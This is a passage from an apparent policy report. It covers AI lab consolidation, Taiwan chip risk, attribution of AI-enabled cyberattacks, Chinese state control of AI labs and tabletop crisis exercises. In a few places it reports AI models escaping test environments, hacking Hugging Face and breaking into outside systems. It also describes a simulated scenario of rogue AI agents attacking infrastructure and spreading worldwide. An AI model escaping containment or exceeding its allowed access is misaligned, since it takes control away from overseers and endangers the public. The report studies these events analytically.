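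Merging labs could also give the leading project more compute for a time, even as the loss of new chips slows its growth. In the illustration, four merged labs start with four times the compute of one. For about a year and a half, the merged project has more compute than a single lab would have had in peacetime. After that it falls behind, because the peacetime lab would have kept tripling its compute. At the other growth rates in the table, the advantage lasts between 1.2 and 1.8 years if the crisis removes 90% of new chips. Several months spent combining the labs' staff, software and data centers would use up much of that time.

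A takeover could therefore briefly accelerate one national project while AI development as a whole slowed. Smaller companies, universities and researchers abroad would lose the most, because they would get chips last. The United States' lead over China could also shrink, because Huawei makes a small share of the world's AI chips in mainland Chinese factories that a blockade of Taiwan would not directly stop. Washington might see a shrinking lead as another reason to concentrate its compute.

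Financial trouble could also lead governments to take stakes in AI companies. These companies depend on investors who expect rapid growth and might leave once growth in compute nearly stopped. A government that rescued a lab or a cloud company could demand a share of it, as the US government did with the insurer AIG in 2008. Even in peacetime, the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025. A rescue would not necessarily speed up AI development, because its main purpose would be to keep essential services running.

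### Could the AGI race itself cause a war?

The political scientist James Fearon argued in a 1995 article that countries may fight even when war is costly if one of them expects the other to become much stronger and cannot trust it to hold back later. Leaders who thought AGI would give a rival permanent dominance would be in that position. Beijing might see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to slow American AI before the United States gained that dominance.

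American export controls may strengthen this motive. Taiwan's chips are often called its "silicon shield", because an attack would deprive the attacker of them. The less access China has to TSMC's best chips, the less it loses by cutting them off. Japan's decision for war in 1941 is a partial precedent. After the United States stopped oil exports that summer, Japanese leaders saw their reserves shrinking and attacked in December. But Japan could hope to capture oil fields in Southeast Asia. China could deny TSMC's chips to others more easily than it could obtain them by invading, because an invading army could not expect to run the fabs, which need foreign machines, software, chemicals and maintenance as well as TSMC's own engineers.

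There are good reasons to doubt that AI would decide whether China attacks or blockades Taiwan. Beijing claimed the island long before anyone was racing to build AGI, and its leaders care about unification, national pride and the Communist Party's hold on power. The costs to China would also be severe. Bloomberg estimates that even a blockade would reduce China's output by about 9% in the first year.

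A blockade would also be a poor way to stop an AGI project that was close to success. It would leave all the installed American compute in place and probably give Washington more reason to combine it, so Beijing could bring about the state program it feared. An attack would make more sense as a way to slow AI over several years, and Chinese leaders would have that motive only if they thought AGI was dangerous but still some way off.

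No public evidence shows that either government is planning around this logic, so the race is better seen as something that could add to an existing dispute. It could give a leader who wanted to use a blockade to harm American AI a reason to act early, because a blockade will do less harm as more chip production moves to Arizona. That move could also make Washington less willing to defend Taiwan, as some Taiwanese fear. Neither change will come quickly, because most of TSMC's newest capacity would remain in Taiwan even after the company completed the Arizona fabs announced before July 2026.

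## Does it matter whether a rival or the technology is blamed?

A blockade of Taiwan would leave little doubt about who was responsible. After an AI-enabled attack, people could blame a foreign government, a criminal gang, the lab that built the model, or AI in general. Securitization theory suggests that governments speed up AI development when a rival is blamed and restrict it when the technology is blamed. The events of 2026 fit that idea only loosely.

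### How attribution works

Investigators begin with technical traces, such as malicious code and the internet addresses of the computers that sent it. They compare these with traces from earlier attacks, because a group that reuses its code or servers leaves a recognizable pattern. But traces can be misleading. In December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned that an address involved in an attack may later belong to a harmless service. Attackers can also fake the label that identifies their software to a website, sometimes adding reassuring words such as "authorized". Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) reports that Chinese state-sponsored groups hide behind networks of hijacked home and office devices, one of which infected more than 200,000 devices. These networks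 can make an attack from abroad seem to come from a nearby router.

Intelligence can provide better evidence, such as an intercepted conversation between the attackers. In 2014 Dutch intelligence officers reportedly used a security camera in the building where Russian hackers worked to watch them arrive.

Naming the attacker is a political decision. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty about who attacked from deniability, which lets an attacker refuse to admit it. A government may be sure of the culprit and still say nothing, because publishing its proof would reveal an unrepaired flaw or show how it detects intruders. Silence can also spare leaders from public pressure to retaliate.

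### What AI changes

AI adds more parties to blame, and they may be in different countries. The developer of the program Artex, reportedly a Chinese security engineer, denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, Greig writes. Artex can run on Chinese or American models, and its users can rent or hijack computers almost anywhere. Amazon found groups with links to China using Artex to steal access keys for AI models, then using the stolen keys to pay for the search for more. A lab checking its records of such an attack would first find the customer whose key the thieves had taken.

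AI may also erase the familiar patterns that help investigators group attacks by author. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, describes a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its stock of malware. If this becomes common, Uren expects such grouping to become much harder.

However, labs have a kind of evidence that investigators used to lack. In 2025 Anthropic attributed the espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002 (Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*). The company could read what the hackers had asked Claude to do. When attackers run a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer has no such record. Investigators may therefore learn more about attacks that use closed American models than about those that use open Chinese ones, and American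 labs may get more than their share of the blame.

A state could also claim that its AI agent had exceeded its orders. Sukin and Hedgecock note that scholars worry militaries could use AI to shift responsibility for aggression. The incidents of 2026, in which models left their test environments, would make this excuse harder to dismiss.

### Four combinations of attacker and model

The table is written from the point of view of the country under attack. The demands listed are judgments about what politicians and the public would probably ask for after serious harm.

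| Attacker | Model | Likely demand | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign | Foreign | Retaliation, and acceleration of AI at home | Chinese state-backed hackers' use of Artex against the American company ConnectWise, 2026 |
| Foreign | Domestic | Export limits and identity checks on users | Chinese hackers' use of Claude Code, 2025 |
| Domestic | Foreign | Prosecution, and a ban on the foreign model | Japanese teenagers' alleged use of ChatGPT in a fraud against Rakuten Mobile, 2025 |
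| Domestic | Domestic | Prosecution, company liability, and limits on release | An American soldier's use of ChatGPT before setting off an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel, 2025 |

So far, governments have done less than the table suggests. Washington held a hearing about the Claude Code campaign, Japanese police arrested the teenagers, and OpenAI kept selling ChatGPT after the Las Vegas explosion, in which only the attacker died. These cases did too little harm to show how strong the demands could become.

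A foreign attacker's use of a domestic model would probably increase state control over labs the most, because the government can give orders to the lab but not to the attacker. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 showed that restricting foreign users can cut off everyone's access to a model. Liability would work more slowly, and through courts rather than officials inside the company. A lab that expected to pay for its users' crimes might delay a release or add safeguards.

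Blaming a rival and blaming the technology overlap when attackers use several models, as they did against South Korean banks. An American politician could describe the same attack as proof either that Chinese models are dangerous or that American labs need tighter rules.

### What survey experiments have found

Americans seem more cautious about responding to cyberattacks than to physical ones. In a 2019 experiment by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, people were less willing to support force after a cyberattack than after attacks with comparable effects carried out by other means. Sukin and Hedgecock's survey after the SolarWinds breach also found the public skeptical of retaliation, according to The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*.

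Researchers disagree about how much an attack's damage affects public support for retaliation. Kreps and Das (2017), in *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity*, found that American deaths greatly increased support for airstrikes. Agreement between the two parties about who was responsible had a smaller effect, but it increased support for a wider range of responses. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to uncertainty*, varied the type of attack, its effects, and the certainty and timing of attribution. They found high support for retaliation whatever the damage, and the certainty and timing of attribution mattered most. The results may differ partly because the studies asked different questions, since someone can support punishing a minor attack without supporting airstrikes.

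In a survey of 2,025 Americans, people gave allies the benefit of the doubt more often than rivals when it was unclear who had launched a cyberattack (Jardine, Porter and Shandler, *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, 2024). Respondents chose between pairs of scenarios. In one, intelligence sources might be 70% certain that China was responsible, and in the other, 40% certain that it was Britain, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024). Lower certainty reduced support for retaliation, and party loyalties also affected the answers. An American president with weak evidence would therefore find it easier to win support for punishing China than for punishing Britain.

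The type of attacker also matters. Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave found Americans more willing to retaliate against a state or a terrorist organization than against individuals acting alone. Sukin and Hedgecock ran their 2026 experiment on cadets at the US Military Academy, who may one day advise on such decisions. The cadets were more likely to escalate after a deniable attack, meaning one that was digital or carried out by a proxy group, but their responses were milder than after an open attack. A milder response can still be an escalation because the experiment measured escalation relative to the original attack, so even a modest response to a mild deniable attack can count.

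All these experiments measured support for retaliation, which may not lead to support for building AI faster. An experiment on automated cars that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2020 hints at how people would judge the technology. The researchers described fatal accidents in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them made an error, people blamed that one more, but when both did, people blamed the machine less. If the same holds for AI-enabled attacks, people would blame the model less when there was a human attacker, and restrictions on AI would be more likely after an accident with no attacker.

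### Whom governments blamed in 2026

The table compares four cases from the second half of the year.

| Case | Whom officials named | What followed | Effect on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion in Taiwan, July | Nobody | Repairs and guidance on AI threats | None direct |
| QTFY hacking campaign, August | A "China-linked" group | Technical advice to likely targets | None direct |
| Artex attacks, November alert | "A variety of malicious cyber actors" | Warnings and a letter from two senators | Calls for defensive AI and for standards on AI agents |
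| Binance theft, October | North Korea | Frozen funds, forfeiture and a push for sanctions | None direct |

Taiwan's government named no country after the July attack, though many people suspected China, SC Media reported. It may have lacked proof, since anyone can plant notes in simplified Chinese. It may also have wanted to protect its sources or avoid a confrontation with a much stronger neighbor. The United States runs less risk than Taiwan does when it accuses China. On August 26, the FBI, the NSA and the military's Cyber National Mission Force published a joint advisory, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The term "China-linked" left open how far the Chinese government had directed the group.

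In November the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) described the tool and the models behind it in detail but blamed no state. Microsoft and Amazon were more willing to point to China. The senators' letter that followed the FBI's alert dealt mostly with the technology.

Attribution was much faster in the Binance case. On October 29, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. By the next day, a private firm that analyzes cryptocurrency transactions had said that a North Korean unit was probably responsible, according to Scripps News' *North Korean hackers suspected in record $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* (2026). The FBI accused North Korea on October 31, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*.

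The hackers had destroyed tools and traces as they went, but the FBI already knew the group, TraderTraitor, from earlier thefts, including one of $1.4 billion in 2025. Many cryptocurrency transfers are also public, but Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, quotes a researcher who warned that people tracing the money might be watching the Chinese launderers who had taken it over rather than the hackers.

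North Korea called the accusation "absurd" and objected to attempts to politicize the issue. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarizes the account Binance published the next day. According to that account, the hackers tricked an engineer with a fake job interview, installed malicious software and compromised some of the company's internal AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, thought the only new feature of the theft was that the AI belonged to the victim.

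Governments still treated the Binance theft as a North Korean crime rather than an AI failure. The State Department urged other countries to enforce sanctions, and South Korea considered adding its own (The Korea Times, *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats*, 2026). On November 23, American prosecutors announced a forfeiture action for more than $1.1 billion of the stolen money (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency*, 2026).

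### Does blame determine the response?

Blaming North Korea for the Binance theft did not accelerate AI development. North Korea is not a serious competitor in frontier AI, and a better model would not have recovered the money. Blame is more closely linked to acceleration when the rival is China, whose progress American politicians regularly cite as a reason not to slow down. But fear of China has also led to restrictions, such as the export controls and the pause in cryptography research.

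Blaming the technology has not reliably led to restrictions either. After several labs' models broke into outside systems, the main federal response was a voluntary accord.

The letter from Senators Cantwell and Rounds blamed both a rival and the technology. Greig and Smalley report that the senators complained about the misuse of Chinese models and also said banks worry that they cannot tell whether an AI agent entering an account is rogue or working for a customer. The senators' two main requests, for defensive AI and for security standards on agents, are compatible because a government can pay for one use of AI while limiting another.

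In these few cases, blame predicts whom a measure targets better than whether it speeds up or slows AI development. Officials who blamed North Korea targeted its money, and those who worried about foreign access to Fable 5 gave orders to Anthropic. Whether officials accelerate AI development depends more on whether they think better AI would have stopped the attack. State control over labs is likely to grow most when a domestic lab gets some of the blame, even if everyone agrees the attacker was foreign.

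### Who benefits from each account

Officials who blame a sophisticated foreign enemy can draw attention away from their own weak defenses, and intelligence agencies can use the accusation to ask for money. But accusing a country can disrupt trade or negotiations. The FBI issued its Artex alert six days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, so diplomacy might explain why the alert named no state. That explanation is less likely because many unrelated groups were using Artex, and Washington had accused the China-linked QTFY group only a month before Xi's state visit.

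Companies have similar reasons to emphasize the attacker's skill. Binance's chief executive said the theft was not the result of "one mistake or one breach". The company's evidence of several compromised devices supports this, but the statement also made Binance look less careless. An AI lab whose model helped an attacker would also have reason to talk about a foreign spy agency rather than its own safeguards.

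Campaigners for a pause benefit if people mainly blame the AI model for an attack, while advocates of a race benefit if people mainly blame China. Both sides can argue honestly, because a large attack usually has several causes and each side can emphasize a real one.

### The cost of blaming too early

In February 1998, hackers broke into US military computers while Washington was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq. Some officials suspected Iraq, partly because the attacks had passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. The hackers turned out to be two California teenagers and an Israeli. Some politicians and journalists made a similar mistake when they suspected Iraq of sending the 2001 anthrax letters. In 2018, Russian hackers disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software they had built to resemble North Korea's.

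Early accounts changed in 2026 too. The FBI first said that the ConnectWise attack had given hackers access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. Six days later, JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted a version that mentioned only attempted sign-ins. The original alert appeared during a wave of outages that included a nationwide halt to flights. Stanton's *What is ARTEX?* (2026) found no evidence connecting the outages to Artex, and the director of national intelligence attributed many of them to rushed software repairs. If officials had blamed China that weekend, they might have retaliated for failures that Americans had caused.

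A simple calculation shows how sure officials should be. Suppose that retaliating against the real attacker brings a benefit *B*, that retaliating against an innocent country costs *C*, and that officials have picked the right country with probability *p*. Retaliation is worthwhile only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a mistake does three times as much harm as a success does good, officials should be more than 75% certain before responding. The 70% certainty about China in the survey scenario would not be enough. If officials wait, though, attacks may continue and support for a response may fade.

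Officials can order repairs without naming an attacker, but action against a lab requires certainty that the attack depended on the lab's model. If officials are not certain, they could start by temporarily suspending access to the model, provided that defenders do not need it. They can restore access within days, while a takeover of the lab would be much harder to undo.

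## Could a crisis lead China to take direct control of frontier AI?

A crisis might change less in China than in the United States, because Beijing already has more ways to influence its labs and faces fewer legal limits. China's leading developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Alibaba and ByteDance, all private companies. Direct control would mean that officials, rather than the companies, decide what these labs research and train.

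### What Beijing already controls

Since August 2023, companies have had to assess and register a generative AI service before offering it to the Chinese public. Regulators check, among other things, whether its answers break political rules. Models that a company uses only for its own research are exempt, so registration does not control what labs train.

Beijing is also tightening its control over releases abroad. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The rules would apply when a company transfers the underlying technology or runs it on foreign servers, but not when foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps. Days later, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax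 had completed registration to release open models and license them overseas, so open release can continue with the state's permission.

The Communist Party has its own organizations inside companies. Chinese law requires companies to support them, and Party rules call for one wherever at least three Party members work. Some state investors also hold "golden shares", small stakes that come with unusual powers. In 2021 a state investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. The state may take a larger stake in DeepSeek. Angela Huyue Zhang (2026) wrote in June that the state's AI investment fund was reportedly finalizing talks to join the company's first outside funding round.

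Regulators can also block a sale or review a company's data practices. Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy the AI startup Manus for $2 billion. China's commerce ministry began investigating the next month, and in April regulators stopped the deal, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (2026). In September the internet regulator was reportedly checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' questions to Anthropic's Claude, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

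The state is also a major customer and supplier of compute. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes government projects to pool scarce computing resources for training models. One of the main organizers is Peng Cheng Lab, a state-backed laboratory that forms partnerships between companies and researchers. MERICS warns that poor coordination could fragment these projects and waste money.

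The newest controls restrict foreign travel. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to go abroad. By late September, officials had told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026). This was not a blanket ban, but officials reportedly planned to cover more people. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, according to a second Newtalk report.

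### Why Beijing might not need to seize a lab

In The Cairo Review, Triolo argues that these powers make formal seizure less necessary. Officials can steer a lab through licenses, purchasing, compute and Party channels while its owners keep taking commercial risks. A takeover could drive away the engineers and slow the experiments that made the lab valuable. Triolo names five conditions under which Beijing would still consider harder measures:

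1. A lab becomes strategically indispensable but resists the state's guidance, especially on military or security work.
2. A model contributes to a serious incident, such as a cyberattack, biological misuse, social unrest or a flow of politically sensitive information that regulators cannot stop.
3. A war or acute crisis breaks out over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to compute.
4. American or allied labs cross a dangerous capability threshold while China depends on private companies whose incentives differ from the state's.
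5. The state loses control of compute, for instance because labs rely on foreign data centers or foreign capital.

Triolo thinks the fourth condition may be the most important. Even then, he expects Beijing to begin with tighter licensing, mandatory access to models, control over compute, partnerships with state companies and limits on overseas use. It would take formal ownership only if these measures failed, or if one company became both essential and unmanageable.

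Some of the conditions already hold in part. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Chinese companies were training models in Southeast Asian data centers to use Nvidia chips, which is close to the fifth condition. Anthropic's Mythos was an early version of the fourth. Beijing has since tightened its rules on exports and travel without taking over a lab, as Triolo would expect. But this is weak evidence of how Beijing would act in a severe crisis, because it was also tightening control in quieter times.

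### The case for centralization

The opposing argument is that a war or an American breakthrough would make steering look too slow. Beijing has a model for a state-led effort in its "new national system", under which state institutions, laboratories and companies work together on strategic technologies. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research organization, argues that AGI is already part of this approach. It traces local AGI initiatives back to 2020 and finds AGI-linked targets in the national "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. Chinese labs also have more to gain than American ones from pooling resources, because export controls leave them with fewer chips.

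China's own history includes both successful and costly attempts at central direction.

| Episode | Main cause | Outcome | Effect on speed | Effect on talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and missile program, from 1955 | American nuclear threats | Atomic bomb in 1964, hydrogen bomb in 1967, satellite in 1970 | Strong acceleration | Gathered scientists trained abroad, then exposed some to political violence |
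| Relocation of industry inland (the "Third Front"), from 1964 | Fear of war with the United States, and later the Soviet Union | New railways, steelworks and weapons plants, many of them inefficient | Faster military construction, slower growth elsewhere | Sent about 4 million people to the interior |
| Action against technology companies, 2020–2022 | Concerns about finance, monopoly and data | Fines and canceled listings; companies stayed private | Slowed consumer internet companies | Layoffs, and founders who withdrew from public life |

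The nuclear program is China's strongest precedent for a state AGI program. Mao Zedong approved it in January 1955, during a crisis over islands held by Taiwan. The Soviet Union helped at first but withdrew its specialists in 1960, during a severe famine in China. Some leaders wanted to suspend the work, but Mao kept it going. In 1962 the Party created a commission under Premier Zhou Enlai that could give orders to ministries and factories across the country. China then went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb in 32 months, faster than any other country.

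The program relied on people trained abroad, including Qian Xuesen, a missile scientist whom the United States had detained for five years. State direction did not protect all of them. In 1968, during the Cultural Revolution, a mob beat the missile materials expert Yao Tongbin to death. The program also had no competing private labs to disrupt, since the government had taken over most private industry by 1956.

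The Third Front had a clearer trigger. Mao proposed moving industry away from the coast in May 1964, but colleagues preferred a plan focused on food and clothing. After American and North Vietnamese forces clashed in the Gulf of Tonkin that August, the leadership quickly adopted his proposal. Through 1980, the interior regions received about 40% of the country's construction investment. The war China had prepared for never came, and from the 1980s the government closed or moved many of the plants because they were too remote to run efficiently.

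China's recent action against technology companies began without a foreign crisis. In November 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share listing two days before trading was due to start. They fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion the following April. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, and Alibaba's workforce shrank by about 20,000 in the year to March 2023. Beijing then eased the pressure on these companies in order to revive economic growth, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng to a meeting meant to reassure private companies.

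Whether AGI resembles the hydrogen bomb therefore matters a great deal. Unlike the bomb, which had one customer and a goal that other countries had shown to be achievable, frontier AI has millions of customers, and nobody knows which research approach will work best, so competition is valuable. An American breakthrough would weaken the case for competition, because if Chinese officials knew that a particular kind of system was possible and roughly how to build it, they could concentrate people and chips on copying it.

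### Chinese policy in 2026

China's published plans for AI emphasize using it widely. According to Triolo, the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) calls for government purchases and leasing of compute, model evaluation, and a national system to monitor and direct computing resources. The plan also calls for managing AI risks throughout a system's life. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Party's Central Committee promised "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and several other fields, but it did not include AI models in that list.

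On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said the agency would first concentrate on using AI in dangerous, dirty, tiring or complicated work, such as mining and disaster relief (Caijing, 2026). The agency would also speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). China still has no national law devoted to AI.

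Wang noted that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world that year. They may have added urgency, but they did not trigger the plan for a law. The agency had made a similar promise on July 31, IT之家 reported, soon after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. But the government's 2023 legislative plan already listed an AI law, and in March the justice minister had spoken of faster work on AI legislation.

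Emergency planning for AI also began earlier. China's national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, covers AI safety risks. That April, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, to build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response in AI. Zhong Yan's July 2026 article on Qiushi's website and Qing Yuan's November essay in Qiushi repeat this instruction in nearly identical sentences.

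The November essay matters because of where it appeared. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called its warning about human survival the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The meaning of the term that English-language readers translate as "intelligence explosion" is also in doubt, since some Chinese readers understand it more loosely as a burst of progress. The essay shows that people close to the Party leadership can now discuss such risks openly, but not that the leadership would stop a training run to avoid them.

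### How the response might vary by crisis

**A cyberattack** would probably lead China to speed up work on defensive AI and tighten state control somewhat. Qing Yuan wrote that criminals had used AI in automated attacks on water and power systems in several cities in 2026, and proposed using AI to detect risks sooner. Wang made a similar argument, saying that a Chinese model had performed well in helping to deal with an international security emergency (Sina Finance, 2026). Officials would have more reason to impose restrictions if attackers used a Chinese open model against China. They could then refuse to register further open releases, though they could not recall copies already downloaded.

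**An AI accident** could lead to a sharp but temporary restriction. The nearest Chinese precedent is the response to a collision between two high-speed trains near Wenzhou in July 2011, which killed 40 people. The government cut train speeds and suspended approvals for new lines, but construction later recovered, and some trains returned to their old top speed in 2017. Officials can restrict a technology that the state owns and is proud of, and can relax those restrictions once public anger fades.

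The Straits Times (2026) reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese officials were already preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers had described. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a government safety framework warns that AI development may begin to accelerate itself. After the Hugging Face hack, Zhong Yan called for faster governance rather than a halt. That position was easy to take when the failure was an American company's, and would be harder to maintain after an accident at a Chinese lab. Political damage might also matter more than technical danger. A model that spread forbidden information to millions of people could bring a harsher response than one that escaped from a test without doing visible harm.

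**An American breakthrough** is the most likely reason for Beijing to both accelerate and consolidate AI development. The reaction to Mythos, an American model, is a limited test of this. In the summer of 2026, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that concern about models such as Mythos had added to these efforts. The main proposals would protect Chinese technology from foreigners, and none would merge the labs. Officials might have gone further if Mythos had looked impossible to match, but the Chinese security company 360 said in June that it had developed comparable tools.

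If a larger American lead did prompt a national project, Beijing might first pool compute but leave the companies separate. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others could compete for time on a shared cluster, and officials could later give most of it to the most successful team. This would preserve some competition but give the state more power to choose the winner.

**A war over Taiwan** would bring the most state control. China's 2010 National Defense Mobilization Law lets the government requisition civilian property during a mobilization, so officials would not have to improvise legal authority as Truman tried to. They would probably direct data centers to military work first, much as an American government might. The effect on speed is less certain. China would lose any remaining access to foreign chips, but its own chip factories could keep working if they escaped attack and still had imported materials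 and spare parts. Data centers near the coast would be vulnerable. China has been building others in its western regions since 2022, mainly because power is cheaper there, and these might become the core of a wartime program.

### Command and talent

Competition among private companies has served China well. In a September commentary, Zhou Li (2026) points to open models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu that came close to the best American systems on some tests and cost much less to use. The companies use different methods, and each can learn from what the others publish. A single state lab would have more chips but fewer independent ideas, and its managers might hide failures from the officials who control their budget.

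Travel restrictions could keep experienced researchers in China, but ambitious younger ones might leave before they became important enough to restrict, according to Bloomberg coverage cited by InternetUA. The legal rules are narrower than the reported practice. A regulation in force since September 15 lets officials impose exit bans on citizens who break technology export rules and endanger industrial or technological security. *841 号令深度解读*, a law firm's analysis (宋 and 管, 2026), finds that the regulation does not generally require citizens to get permission to leave. But the political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that officials could easily stretch such vague terms (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

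Automated research could weaken this constraint, as it could in American labs. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If that worked, officials would have less reason to tolerate several companies duplicating one another's work, but they would still need engineers who could tell whether the systems' outputs were truthful.

### How well can outsiders judge Beijing's intentions?

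Most evidence about Beijing's plans comes from official texts that avoid disagreement or from anonymous sources quoted by foreign news organizations, and both have gaps. For example, the September regulation does not show that the families of some AI executives reportedly need permission to go on vacation. In March 2026, before the regulation existed, Chinese authorities reportedly stopped the head of Manus from leaving the country. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese organization that studies trade controls, concludes that the regulation gives such bans a clear legal basis. In that case the law followed the practice, so the absence of a law on state direction of AI labs would be little reassurance.

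A decision to start a state AGI program might also stay secret, as Mao's 1955 decision to build nuclear weapons did. American satellites later photographed the test site, and the US government announced in September 1964 that China might soon explode a bomb. The first test still surprised American analysts, because the debris showed that the bomb used uranium instead of the plutonium they had expected.

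Changes in the labs' behavior might reveal more than official statements. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb. China's leading labs publish the weights of many of their best models, so a sudden stop would be easy to see. But it would not necessarily indicate a secret program, because the proposed export controls could also lead the labs to stop publishing.

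## What have players done in simulated AI crises?

Researchers have asked officials and experts to act out AI crises that no government has yet faced. In a tabletop exercise, players take the roles of decision-makers and discuss how to respond to an invented emergency. A facilitator then tells them what happens next, and they discuss it again. Most AI exercises end with a recommendation and don't test whether it would have worked, unlike the war games about Taiwan, which used rules to determine who won.

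The discussions show which options players notice, which facts they want before choosing, and where nobody seems to have the authority to act. They cannot show how likely a real decision is. If four groups play a scenario and none of them takes over an AI lab, the share of similar groups that would do so could still be as high as 53%. At that rate, four groups in a row would leave the labs alone about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). More runs would narrow this range for people playing that game, but would not show how likely a president is to take over a lab.

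### RAND's exercises

By October 2025, RAND had run nine AI crisis scenarios a total of 52 times, according to Girven, who works on the series. By 2026 it had run hundreds of simulations, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. In the standard format, 10 to 16 players spend two hours playing the Principals Committee, the president's most senior national security advisers. They hear a briefing, discuss options and recommend a response to the president. The crisis then usually gets worse, and they try again. The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

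*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a simulated crisis, with 50 players in all. The scenario begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking control of factories.

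In every run, the response depended on whom the players suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. Since the United States could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its help at the same time, players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised.

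Players in all four runs wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but they did not know which machines those were or whether the government could get them shut down. The companies that built and operated the machines, including foreign ones, would have to cooperate. Once they learned that AI agents were responsible, players wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

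Smith and colleagues report no proposal to take over a lab. Many players noted that most AI experts work in the private sector, so the government might need partnerships with labs to analyze a rogue model. In every run, at least some players also wanted a plan for quickly developing AI-based cyber defenses, even though the attack came from an uncontrolled AI.

In the Two Moonshots scenario, which bears more directly on a state AGI program, US intelligence reports that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that, in six runs, players often recommended investment and looser energy rules, and saw opportunities to give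 labs access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures would accelerate AI development and tie the labs more closely to the state, while leaving them in private hands.

In Two Moonshots, players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive action, even if that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends an exercise on the harder question of when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

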